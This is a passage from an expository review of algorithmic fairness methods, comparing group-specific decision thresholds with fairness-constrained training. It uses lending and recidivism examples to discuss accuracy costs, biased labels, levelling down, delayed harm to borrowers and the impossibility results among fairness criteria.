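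Blake Woodworth and colleagues described cases of this kind in 2017. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of them in their data, probably because gradient boosting gets close to the best possible scores on large tables of census records. The same may not be true of images and text, which they did not test. A network that classifies photographs can rely on a background or a hairstyle instead of better evidence, and changing the threshold won't make it use that evidence. The experiment also covered only error rates, so it doesn't show how thresholds compare under other criteria, such as predictive parity.

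### Later comparisons

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes giving the best trade-off as the main advantage of training methods. Some new evidence supports this. When Liu and colleagues tested their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on Adult, it left a gap in true positive rates of 2.3 points with 83.3% accuracy, while thresholds designed for equalized odds left a gap of 2.1 points with 80.3% accuracy. The gaps are close enough to compare, but Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, and they report one result for each method instead of a curve. Without unprocessing, it is hard to tell whether the penalty reduced the gap more effectively or started with better scores.

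Sakata and Fukuchi tested both approaches on images as well as tables. Their own method trains a network whose scores are thresholded later. They proved that loosening the fairness requirement recovers more accuracy when many people's scores lie close to the cut-off that gives exact equality, so their training moves scores towards that cut-off. The table shows the area covered by each method's trade-off curve for demographic parity, averaged over five runs, where a larger area is better. EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for each balance of fairness and accuracy.

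| Data set | Thresholds alone | Training for thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace photographs | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

Training for thresholds beat thresholds alone on every data set. The difference was clear on the celebrity photographs but well within the variation between runs on Adult. Thresholds alone beat both retraining methods, EPO and FairBiNN, on Adult, lost to both on UTKFace and COMPAS, and came between them on the celebrity photographs. On a second measure, which penalizes a method for the poor results along its curve, thresholds alone scored better than both on all four data sets. Training therefore seems able to improve results more on images, but the retraining methods did not reliably achieve that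 improvement.

Thresholds did better when the training data were deliberately noisy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (*Where to Intervene?*, 2026) trained models on artificial records made under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. The noise that provides this guarantee also obscures patterns in the data. They used four data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, with three model types, twelve privacy levels and 20 random seeds.

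They scored each model by its distance from a perfect one:

√(0.5 × (1 − accuracy)² + 0.5 × gap²)

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also repeated the calculation using a different measure of predictive quality instead of accuracy. Adjusting decisions after training beat the training methods in 79.2% of paired comparisons and beat changing the data before training in 72.8%. They attribute this to training methods having to learn the correction from noisy records, while adjusting decisions works directly on the predictions. They set the adjustments using real records outside the privacy guarantee, which could have given this approach an unfair advantage, but the conclusion was the same when they used private records instead.

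The average differences in score were small, at 0.03 and 0.02. The scores also depend on how the formula weighs accuracy against the gap between groups. It rates 80% accuracy with a 10-point gap slightly above 83% accuracy with a 15-point gap. The only training methods tested were the two versions of the reductions method, so the result doesn't show how penalties or adversaries compare. It also covers only gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. Across all the debiasing methods, those gaps shrank by an average of 8.8 and 11.9 points, but the gap in accuracy between groups grew by 2 points.

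### When the model cannot see the group

The strongest practical reason to change the training is still that group-specific thresholds require knowing each new applicant's group, while a model trained with a penalty, a limit or an adversary can make decisions without that information.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such a model still treats the groups differently, but indirectly, through proxies. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can infer it and in effect apply a separate cut-off to each group. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

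Lipton and colleagues' first example is an invented employer whose past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had 11 years on average and women 5, so the employer hired more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. They trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' limit on covariance and withheld each person's sex. The model hired men and women at nearly equal rates by scoring long-haired people higher. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

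They then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had rated almost equal shares of men and women as good enough, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features gave only weak clues to an applicant's sex. Even so, the debiased model newly rejected 43 people in the test data, including 5 women, all of whom had features more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. A woman who applies to work in machine learning is at a disadvantage because few women did so before her.

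Thresholds avoid this because they keep the order of people within each group. If the lender has to approve 40% of group B, it approves the 40% with the highest chance of repaying. Lipton and colleagues proved for demographic parity that, once the share to approve in each group is fixed, choosing the people with the highest true probabilities gives the most accurate decisions. A model that can't see the group can therefore at best equal thresholds. The lender can also set the thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval.

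In the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's with an ordinary model. The debiased model, which did not use sex as an input, raised this to at most 77.6%. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than 1 further percentage point. Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on five public data sets. At the debiased model's accuracy, thresholds brought selection rates close to equal on four of them, while the debiased model did so on only one. On the fifth, an income data set, thresholds raised women's selection rate to 53% of men's, compared with 29% for the debiased model.

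The proof assumes that the lender knows each person's true probability, much as the 2016 theorem assumes scores close to the best possible. It also doesn't help a lender that cannot use group membership. That lender has to choose among methods that work without it, which need not change the training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, adjust a finished model's scores using a second model that estimates each person's group from the other features. For demographic parity, the size of the adjustment depends on the difference between the person's estimated chance of belonging to a group and that group's overall share.

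In the invented lender's data, group B makes up 40% of all applicants but 73% of those in district 2 and 14% of those in district 1. The adjustment would therefore raise scores in district 2 and lower them in district 1, including for the 120 people from group A who live in district 2 and the 80 from group B who live in district 1. Lipton and colleagues' objection applies here as it does to training methods, but here the lender can see the size of the adjustment and change it without retraining the main model.

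The same researchers tried combining the two approaches on an income data set and one from a Brazilian school examination, aiming for equalized odds and demographic parity. They trained a model until the gap fell below a set level, then adjusted its outputs to narrow the gap further. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone. Sakata and Fukuchi had more success because their training prepares the scores for the thresholds, instead of closing part of the gap and leaving the rest for later.

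## The cost in accuracy and who bears it

Debiasing usually makes a model less accurate, but the size of the loss varies widely. FairBatch nearly closed the gap in true positive rates on COMPAS with no loss of accuracy, while Jiang and Nachum's method raised the error rate on the crime data from 12% to 30%. Some of that difference comes from the methods, and no method can avoid the rest, which comes from the data.

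### Why a limit has a price

A limit on the group gap rules out some ways of deciding. If the lender's baseline already makes the fewest possible errors on the people it will judge, the best of the remaining rules can match it but not beat it. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, measure the price of a limit as

cost = lowest error within the limit − lowest error without a limit

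Limiting the gap lowers accuracy only if the limit is tighter than the gap the baseline already leaves, and tightening the limit never makes the loss smaller. For the gap in selection rates, they also proved that each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The invented lender can cut its gap from 40 points to 20 by approving group B's middle band, which lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. Closing the other 20 points means approving 80 people from B's bottom band, which lowers accuracy by another 6.4 points.

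The price depends on how clear-cut the changed decisions were. Menon and Williamson proved that each one adds to the cost in proportion to the distance between the person's chance of repaying and the cut-off. For plain accuracy and a cut-off of 50%, the number of extra errors is

Σ |2p − 1|

where p is a person's chance of repaying and the sum runs over everyone whose decision changes. Approving someone with a 40% chance is wrong 60% of the time and refusing them is wrong 40% of the time, so the change adds 0.2 errors on average. Eighty such people add 16 errors, while 80 people with a 10% chance add 64. The same weight appears in Sakata and Fukuchi's formula for the accuracy a lender regains by loosening a limit. A limit is therefore cheap when many applicants are borderline cases.

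The number of decisions that must change to narrow the gap in selection rates depends on how closely the outcome follows the group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spread evenly along a scale from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has the good outcome, and everyone above a point t belongs to group A. At t = 0, the perfect rule selects all of group A and nobody from group B, so any narrowing of the gap reduces accuracy. At t = 0.5, the perfect rule also selects a third of group B, so the gap is already about 67 points and any looser limit leaves accuracy unchanged. Because every outcome is certain, each changed decision adds a full error, and accuracy falls in a straight line as the limit tightens. If the chance of a good outcome instead rises gradually along the scale, the first changes affect people near the cut-off and reduce accuracy very little.

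These results describe the best rule available under each limit, and a poor method can lose much more.

### When debiasing raises accuracy

A debiased model can sometimes be more accurate than the baseline, because real baselines fall short of the best possible rule. On three of Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had been debiased.

The baseline may also fit chance patterns in a small group. Suppose the lender has records of ten people in group B with a certain job, and only four of them repaid, although 60% of all such people repay. A model that fits the records closely will refuse everyone in group B with that job. A limit that raises approvals in group B can correct this mistake. The correction lowers accuracy on the training records but raises it among new applicants.

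Finally, the people a model judges may differ from the people in its records. The best possible baseline for last decade's applicants may not be the best for this year's, and the theorem about limits applies only if the two populations are the same. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because training then fits the model to the recorded outcomes, while the lender cares about the real ones.

### How wrong labels distort the price

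Measured accuracy is agreement with the records. In the clerical error example, 160 people in group B repaid but the records show only 120. A perfect model approves all 160 and disagrees with the records about 40 of the 1,000 applicants, so it scores 96%. A model that copies the records, mistakes included, scores 100%. Replacing the copy with the perfect model narrows the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 20 and appears to lower accuracy by 4 points, although it removes 40 errors. The perfect model also appears to violate equalized odds, because its false positive rate on the records is 14.3% in group B and zero in group A.

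The change in accuracy measured from the records can even have the wrong sign. Suppose 20 of the 40 lost payments came from group B's middle band, so that 52 of its 80 people repaid, rather than the 32 in the records. Lowering group B's cut-off to 30% then raises true accuracy by 2.4 points, but accuracy measured from the records falls by 1.6 points.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, criticize researchers for blaming biased labels when they design a method and then trusting the same labels when they test it. They varied the amount and type of bias under controlled conditions and found that fairness could often improve accuracy once the evaluation accounted for the bias. The evidence for this is thin. A reviewer of the version submitted to NeurIPS (2019) objected that all the experiments used synthetic data, and noted that the proposed method learns partly from unlabelled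 records on the assumption that these are fair. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with its experiments.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study a narrower setting, where group A's records are accurate but group B's leave out some people, carry wrong labels, or both. They prove that training on these records with equal opportunity as the fairness constraint can find the model that is best for the true population, even when the bias is extreme.

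A small example shows why. Suppose half of each group has a steady income, and 80% of these people repay, compared with 20% of everyone else. The best rule for both groups is to approve people with a steady income. Now suppose nine in ten of group B's repayments, chosen at random, are missing from the lender's records. Only 8% of group B's steady earners appear to have repaid, so a model that uses group membership rejects them. But steady earners still make up 80% of the recorded repayers in group B, as they do in group A, so the bias has not distorted the true positive rate.

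With 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, a model can satisfy equal opportunity in two ways. Approving group B's 200 steady earners adds 168 errors on the records, while refusing group A's 300 adds 180. Training therefore produces the model with fewer recorded errors, which approves the steady earners in both groups and is correct for the true population. If the files had lost 95% of the repayments, approving group B's steady earners would have added 184 errors, and the trained model would have refused everyone.

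The recovery also depends on payments going missing from the files at random. If the missing payments are mostly those of steady earners, the recorded true positive rate in group B is wrong too, and training with equal opportunity may produce the wrong rule. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the proof from Blum and Stangl's stylized population to any population and any type of model, provided that the most accurate model is fair and meets a robustness condition, and that the amount of bias stays within certain bounds. Jiang and Nachum's reweighting relies on a similar assumption about the true labels. A lender can't check such assumptions from the biased records alone, so the measured loss in accuracy may overstate the real loss by an unknown amount.

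### The price at one lender

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested debiasing on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. A model that approved everyone would be 84.8% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of model quality here. A better measure is AUC (also called AUROC), which reflects how reliably a model ranks repayers above defaulters, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

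None of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734, and the selection rate of a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group was 0.67 times that of other applicants. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but the selection-rate ratio fell to 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765.

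The loss in accuracy depends on which model the adversarial model is compared with. Its AUC is 2.7 points lower than the ordinary neural network's, but a lender that replaced its logistic regression with the adversarial model would gain 3.1 points and have much more equal selection rates.

Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. That is plausible for this lender, but it is one case studied by one researcher, though a peer-reviewed version has appeared in *Risks*. AUC also leaves out part of the cost, because it measures how well a model ranks applicants, not which of them get a loan. The hypothetical lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score data gave up 6.5% of the maximum profit by moving from a single cut-off to equal opportunity, even though its scores did not change. Lenders also usually learn about repayment only from applicants they approved, so their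 records may be a poor guide to the additional people they would approve after debiasing.

### Levelling down

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show who bears it. The invented lender could equalize true positive rates by refusing a random third of group A's top band. That would turn away 96 people who would have repaid, and nobody in group B would gain. Philosophers, including Derek Parfit in the 1990s, have discussed this problem as the levelling-down objection: a smaller inequality is no improvement if it is achieved only by making the better-off worse off.

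Training for accuracy would avoid that option here, because it lowers accuracy by 7.2 points, while lowering group B's cut-off reduces it by only 1.6. In large neural networks the outcome can be worse than ordinary levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing methods, including oversampling, penalties and an adversary, on the celebrity photographs in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They used sex as the protected attribute and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every method lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap between the groups shrank because the group with the higher accuracy lost more. All but one of the methods also lowered the true positive rate.

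Their explanation starts from the fact that large networks make almost no errors in training, which also weakened MinDiff. A limit on a simple model can move errors from one group to the other, but a large network has hardly any training errors to move. Its gap between groups on new images comes from how well it generalizes for each group. A network that guesses at random satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, so anything that makes the network worse for everybody, such as noise in its training, can narrow the gap.

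Zietlow and colleagues tried to improve generalization instead. They used a second network to blend existing faces into new training images, and added more of these images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. The table shows averages over 32 labels.

| Groups and training images | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
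| Sex, 10,000 images | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Sex, 10,000 images | Added faces | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Sex and label, 160,000 images | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Sex and label, 160,000 images | Added faces | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, the network became slightly more accurate both on average and in the worse-served group, but the gap in true positive rates widened. An engineer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the change. With four groups, there was still a trade-off, but it benefited the worst-served group, which gained 6.3 points while average accuracy fell by 1.6. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the error of the worst-served group and collecting more data on that group.

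Defenders of equal rates can reply that the aim is to treat people justly, not to increase equality for its own sake. If part of group A's lead comes from biased records, the group had no fair claim to that part. This reply is more convincing for loans than for a face recognition network that becomes less accurate for everyone.

Engineers can also rule out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline threshold for each group, so that a method can't close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. If the lender has to keep group A's true positive rate at 80% or more, it can close the gap only by approving more of group B's repayers. Some critics of levelling down would replace equality with minimum acceptable rates for every group.

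### A transfer between groups

On tables of records, debiasing more often moves approvals from one group to the other. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including the Kamiran–Calders weights, Zhang and colleagues' adversary and Hardt and colleagues' thresholds. Five data sets and four types of model were combined into 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two. The table shows how often a rate changed significantly from the ordinary model's in the 256 comparisons on the 32 single-attribute tasks.

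| Rate | Favoured group: rose | Favoured group: fell | Disadvantaged group: rose | Disadvantaged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 7.4% | 52.0% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 7.4% | 50.8% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

The tasks with two attributes gave a similar result. Each task had four groups. The selection rate of the most disadvantaged group rose in 67.9% of comparisons, and the rate of the most favoured group fell in 48.8%. The rate of the second most favoured group rose about as often as it fell.

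These findings fit Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The debiased models had an average training error of 9%, so there were errors to move between groups. The gains and losses did not always balance, although Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. Reweighting lowered the favoured group's average selection rate by 4.3 points and raised the other group's by 3.6. The adversary lowered the favoured group's by 2.6 points and raised the other's by only 0.6, which is closer to levelling down.

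The direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact frequency. The five data sets include German Credit and the bank marketing data, whose gaps Han and colleagues found too unstable for testing. Each significance test also compares 20 random splits of the same records, so it may overstate how certain the effect is for new people.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid the transfer, partly because people who expect to lose from a fairness policy tend to resist it. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original records with one trained on altered copies of them. The researchers applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the ordinary model's decisions for everyone else. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this did not significantly change accuracy in 28 of the 32 tasks, and the disadvantaged group did about as well. The favoured group's selection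 rate was significantly higher in 19 tasks, but the gap between the groups' selection rates was significantly wider in 16.

This version needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision, so it faces the same legal objection as group-specific thresholds. It also raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 when MirrorFair applied to everyone. A lender with enough money can approve more people, but a university with a fixed number of places can't admit more of one group without admitting fewer of another.

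### When an approval harms the borrower

Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit for the disadvantaged group, because more of its members get the favourable decision. In lending, a false positive is a borrower who is approved and then defaults. In these tests, Hardt and colleagues' thresholds raised the disadvantaged group's average true positive rate by 2.5 points and its false positive rate by 5.7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Adult, nearly all the extra positive predictions for women were wrong.

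*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* models how borrowers' credit scores change after the loan. Suppose repaying a loan from the invented lender raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Someone with a chance p of repaying can expect a change of 50p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The table shows the effect on group B, averaged over all 400 applicants.

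| Lender's policy for group B | Approved | Repay | Default | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cut-off 50% | 80 | 64 | 16 | +4 |
| Equal opportunity, cut-off 30% | 160 | 96 | 64 | −4 |
| Demographic parity, 60% approved | 240 | 104 | 136 | −21 |

Equal opportunity doubles the number of loans to group B but lowers its average credit score, and demographic parity lowers it much further. Lower scores make the next loan harder to get, so a policy meant to help group B could widen the gap in later years. Outcomes also vary within the group. Of the 80 people in the middle band, 32 repay and gain 50 points each, and 48 default and lose 100 points each.

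The result depends on how much a default lowers a borrower's score. If the drop were only 30 points, each loan to the middle band would raise the borrower's score by 2 points on average, and equal opportunity would help group B as a whole. More approvals also help if the lender was already too cautious. A lender that accepted only people with a 90% chance of repaying would refuse all of group B. A limit that made it approve the top band would raise those borrowers' scores by 20 points on average.

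Wrong labels matter here too. If half of the 40 lost payments came from the middle band, 65% of that band repays, and the average loss per loan shrinks from 40 points to 2.5. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* similarly finds that fairness criteria help in more cases when the lender's measurements underestimate the disadvantaged group. A lender can't tell which of these cases it is in from the selection rate or the true positive rate. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that a fairness criterion should account for what a decision does to people. To do that, the lender would need to know what happens to its borrowers after they repay or default, which its training records don't show.

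## Conflicts with other fairness criteria and other groups

Closing one group gap can open another, as happened with the invented lender's lower cut-off for group B and in several of the tests on Adult. Some of these conflicts depend on the method or the data set, but others follow from arithmetic, and no training method can avoid them.

### Equal error rates and equally reliable approvals

Suppose the lender trains a new model that satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

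| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 288 of 360 | 96 of 120 |
| Defaulters approved | 48 of 240 | 56 of 280 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approvals repaid | 86% | 63% |

The model's approval rate for repayers is the same in both groups, as is its approval rate for defaulters. But group B has more defaulters per repayer, so a larger share of its approvals go to people who default. The model therefore violates both demographic parity and predictive parity.

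The same counting works for any model. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of positive decisions that prove right. Among n people, the model gives a positive decision to TPR × p × n actual positives and FPR × (1 − p) × n actual negatives. The ratio of wrong to right positive decisions is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

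*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the ProPublica dispute. In the Florida records ProPublica analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with the same PPV for both groups could not also have equal error rates. If the lender wants 80% of approvals to be repaid and 80% of repayers to get a loan in each group, the false positive rate has to be 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% in group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% in group B.

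The identity allows one exception. A lender that never approves anyone who would default has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it can satisfy both criteria even if it refuses half the applicants in each group who would repay.

### The theorem for scores

A second result closes that loophole by looking at everyone's score, including the scores of people the lender refuses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

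1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so 40% of the people in a group who score 40% are positives.
2. Actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
3. Actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions together are a version of equalized odds for scores. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the scores predict every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a lender could meet all three by giving everybody the same score, though that score would be useless for telling applicants apart.

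The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of positives. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, the same in both groups. For the invented lender,

240x + 360y = 360

280x + 120y = 120

The first equation gives x = 1.5(1 − y) and the second gives x = 0.43(1 − y). Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would describe the same line, so many values of x and y would satisfy them. The lender's baseline scores are calibrated, so they fail the other two conditions. Repayers average 71% in group A and 55% in group B, and defaulters average 43% and 19%.

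Nothing in the proof depends on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges as well as to every training method.

### Gains on several criteria at once

The theorem rules out meeting all three conditions exactly, but better predictions can still improve several criteria at once. Suppose the lender obtains rent records for group B, which split the group's middle band into 40 people of whom 32 repaid and 40 people of whom none did. The lender approves the first 40 as well as the top band.

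| Gap between the groups | Baseline | With rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40 points | 30 points |
| True positive rate | 26.7 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | 24.3 points | 21.4 points |
| Share of approvals repaid | 0 | 0 |

Three gaps shrink, the fourth stays at zero, and accuracy rises from 78.4% to 80.8%. The identity requires the remaining gap in false positive rates.

The criteria are also easier to satisfy together if small differences between groups are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must come close to one of the two exceptions, but a tolerance of a few points is not close to zero. Suppose the lender approves 220 people in group A, of whom 198 repay, and 80 people in group B, of whom 68 repay. The groups are then within 5 points on true positive rates (55% and 57%), false positive rates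 (9% and 4%) and the share of approvals repaid (90% and 85%), although their base rates differ by 30 points. The lender would make far fewer loans, and it would need better scores than the baseline's, because only 80% of people in the baseline's top band repay.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for such selections in five real data sets, covering 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each combination, they searched for a selection that was wrong for 30% of the people selected and that made false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV nearly equal across groups. They found at least one in 29 of the 32 combinations. They suggest, as a rough guide, that a 5-point tolerance is usually workable when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

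Base rates near 50% made the search easier. For long commutes in New York, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and suitable selections could include anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people. For a German exam in Ukraine, base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and no suitable selection existed.

However, the search used the true outcomes, so it shows only that a suitable set of people exists. A lender choosing among new applicants doesn't know who will repay, and training may not find a model that selects such a set. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open.

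Equal accuracy is easier to combine with equal error rates than equal PPV is. The equalized-odds model above is 80% accurate in both groups without any further effort. If Δ is the difference in base rates and γ is the tolerance, up to half of Δ, Bell and colleagues' formula for the share of all pairs of error rates that can meet the three limits is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For the lender's 30-point difference, this is 56% with a tolerance of 5 points and 13% with a tolerance of 1 point.

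### What calibration still allows

A lender may insist on calibrated scores, because otherwise its loan officers have a reason to interpret the same score differently for each group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated but imperfect scores can equalize only one error measure across groups, such as the average score of defaulters or the average gap between repayers' scores and 100%.

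If the lender can't improve either group's scores, it has to worsen the better-served group's scores. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in that group with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method of equalizing the measure has lower error.

Even this may be impossible. In the lender's baseline, repayers' scores fall short of 100% by an average of 29 points in group A and 45 points in group B. Giving everyone in group A a score of 60% would raise its shortfall only to 40 points. Adding the rent records lowers group B's shortfall to 34 points, which the lender could match by replacing a random 47% of group A's scores with 60%. This replacement would help nobody in group B, and some people in group A with a 10% chance of repaying would get a loan while others with identical records would not.

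Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. On Adult, it equalized one error measure between men and women but widened the gap in the other. On a heart disease data set, it did little harm because the groups were nearly equal already. On COMPAS, it could not equalize false positives, because that would have required making white defendants' scores worse than if they had all received the same score.

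### Similar people and imagined alternatives

Group criteria constrain averages, so they can conflict with individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. Formally, it requires

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where s is the score and d is a measure, chosen for the task, of how different two people are.

An example from Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, shows the conflict. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in the COMPAS data and supposed that courts should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Equalizing false positive rates at the lowest cost would require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence of the paper gives the thresholds the other way round, but the rest of its argument requires this order.)

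Suppose a white defendant has a risk of 24% and a Black defendant has a risk of 26%. Under the single threshold, the court releases the white defendant and detains the Black defendant. Under the two thresholds, it does the reverse. Closing the gap has changed both decisions, although nothing about either person has changed. Any single threshold also treats some people with nearly identical risks differently, because they fall on either side of it. But the two thresholds treat white and Black defendants differently even when their risk is exactly the same, if that risk is between 17% and 31%.

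Whether this is unfair depends on whether the risk estimates are right. If some of the lender's lost payments came from group B's middle band, people there are more creditworthy than people in group A with the same score. A lower cut-off for group B then treats equally creditworthy people more alike.

*Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes counterfactual fairness, a criterion from a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues, as requiring that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. The comparison also accounts for everything else that would have been different as a result. If employers pay people in group B less for the same work, an applicant from B would have had a higher income as a member of A. A model that uses income can therefore violate the criterion even if it isn't given the applicant's group.

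Equal rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose the lender approves someone in group B with a score of 40% because B has a lower cut-off. If group membership has no effect on income or payment history, the same person in group A would still score 40%, and the lender would refuse the loan. If membership of B had lowered the person's income, the score in group A might be 55%, and the lender would still approve the loan. Hardt and colleagues used two imaginary populations to show that the lender can't tell which is true from scores, outcomes and groups alone. It also needs a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives.

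A simpler test flips the group attribute and leaves every other feature alone. In *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, Singh (2026) adds the average squared change in the score to the loss as a penalty. On four synthetic hiring data sets, this reduced the change by more than 90% and lowered accuracy by about 5%. But in the logistic regression that Singh used, the penalty mostly pushes the weights on the protected attributes towards zero, which is close to deleting those attributes. The lender's district model has a large gap in approvals, but it would pass this test perfectly because the group is not one of its inputs. Singh acknowledges that the method does not account for the effects of correlated features.

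### Groups left out of the objective

Changing decisions to help one group also changes the approval rates of every other group those people belong to. Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are over 40, and the baseline approves 240 of them and 200 of the 500 younger applicants. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender approves group B's middle band, which contains 64 older and 16 younger people. This closes the gap in true positive rates between groups A and B but widens the age gap in selection rates from 8 to 17.6 percentage points. Amsterdam had a similar problem involving parents when it tried out its reweighted welfare model.

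Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often this happens. They took five data sets with two protected attributes each, corrected for one attribute and checked the gap on the other. They tested each of the 11 methods in 120 scenarios, using four types of model and three fairness measures, and averaged each result over 20 runs.

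| Method | Other gap widened | Widened significantly, with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiran–Calders weights | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Prejudice Remover penalty | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds method | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% |

The second column of figures is more informative, because a method with no real effect on the other attribute would still widen its gap in about half the scenarios by chance. The 49.2% for the weights is therefore not a sign of harm. The adversary and the penalty did real damage in at least two out of five scenarios. The method that balances the data by creating artificial records was the worst on the first measure and widened the other gap in 88.3% of scenarios.

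One of the other methods changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. If the engineer corrects for sex, the borderline cases are often white women and non-white men, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. The method then gives more white women the good decision and more non-white men the bad one, which widens the gap between races.

Chen and colleagues also found less damage where the two advantaged groups overlapped more. This makes sense, because helping one disadvantaged group then tends to help the other. But the pattern is weak evidence about any particular data set, because the correlations between attributes were all tiny, from −0.07 to 0.10, and two medical data sets with almost the same correlation gave quite different results.

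The obvious remedy is to include both attributes in the objective. Doing so raised the average loss in accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.4%, but it roughly doubled the loss in F1, a measure that balances finding the positives against labelling too many people positive, from 0.8% to 1.7%. How well the remedy worked also depended on the method. Reweighting for both attributes narrowed the largest gap between combined subgroups in 90% of scenarios, while the adversary did so in only 37%. The remedy is also limited to attributes that were recorded.

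### Which criterion to train for

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend which criterion to give up. Chouldechova argues that the choice depends on the use. Demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where society may want equal representation, but it is hard to justify for predicting crime.

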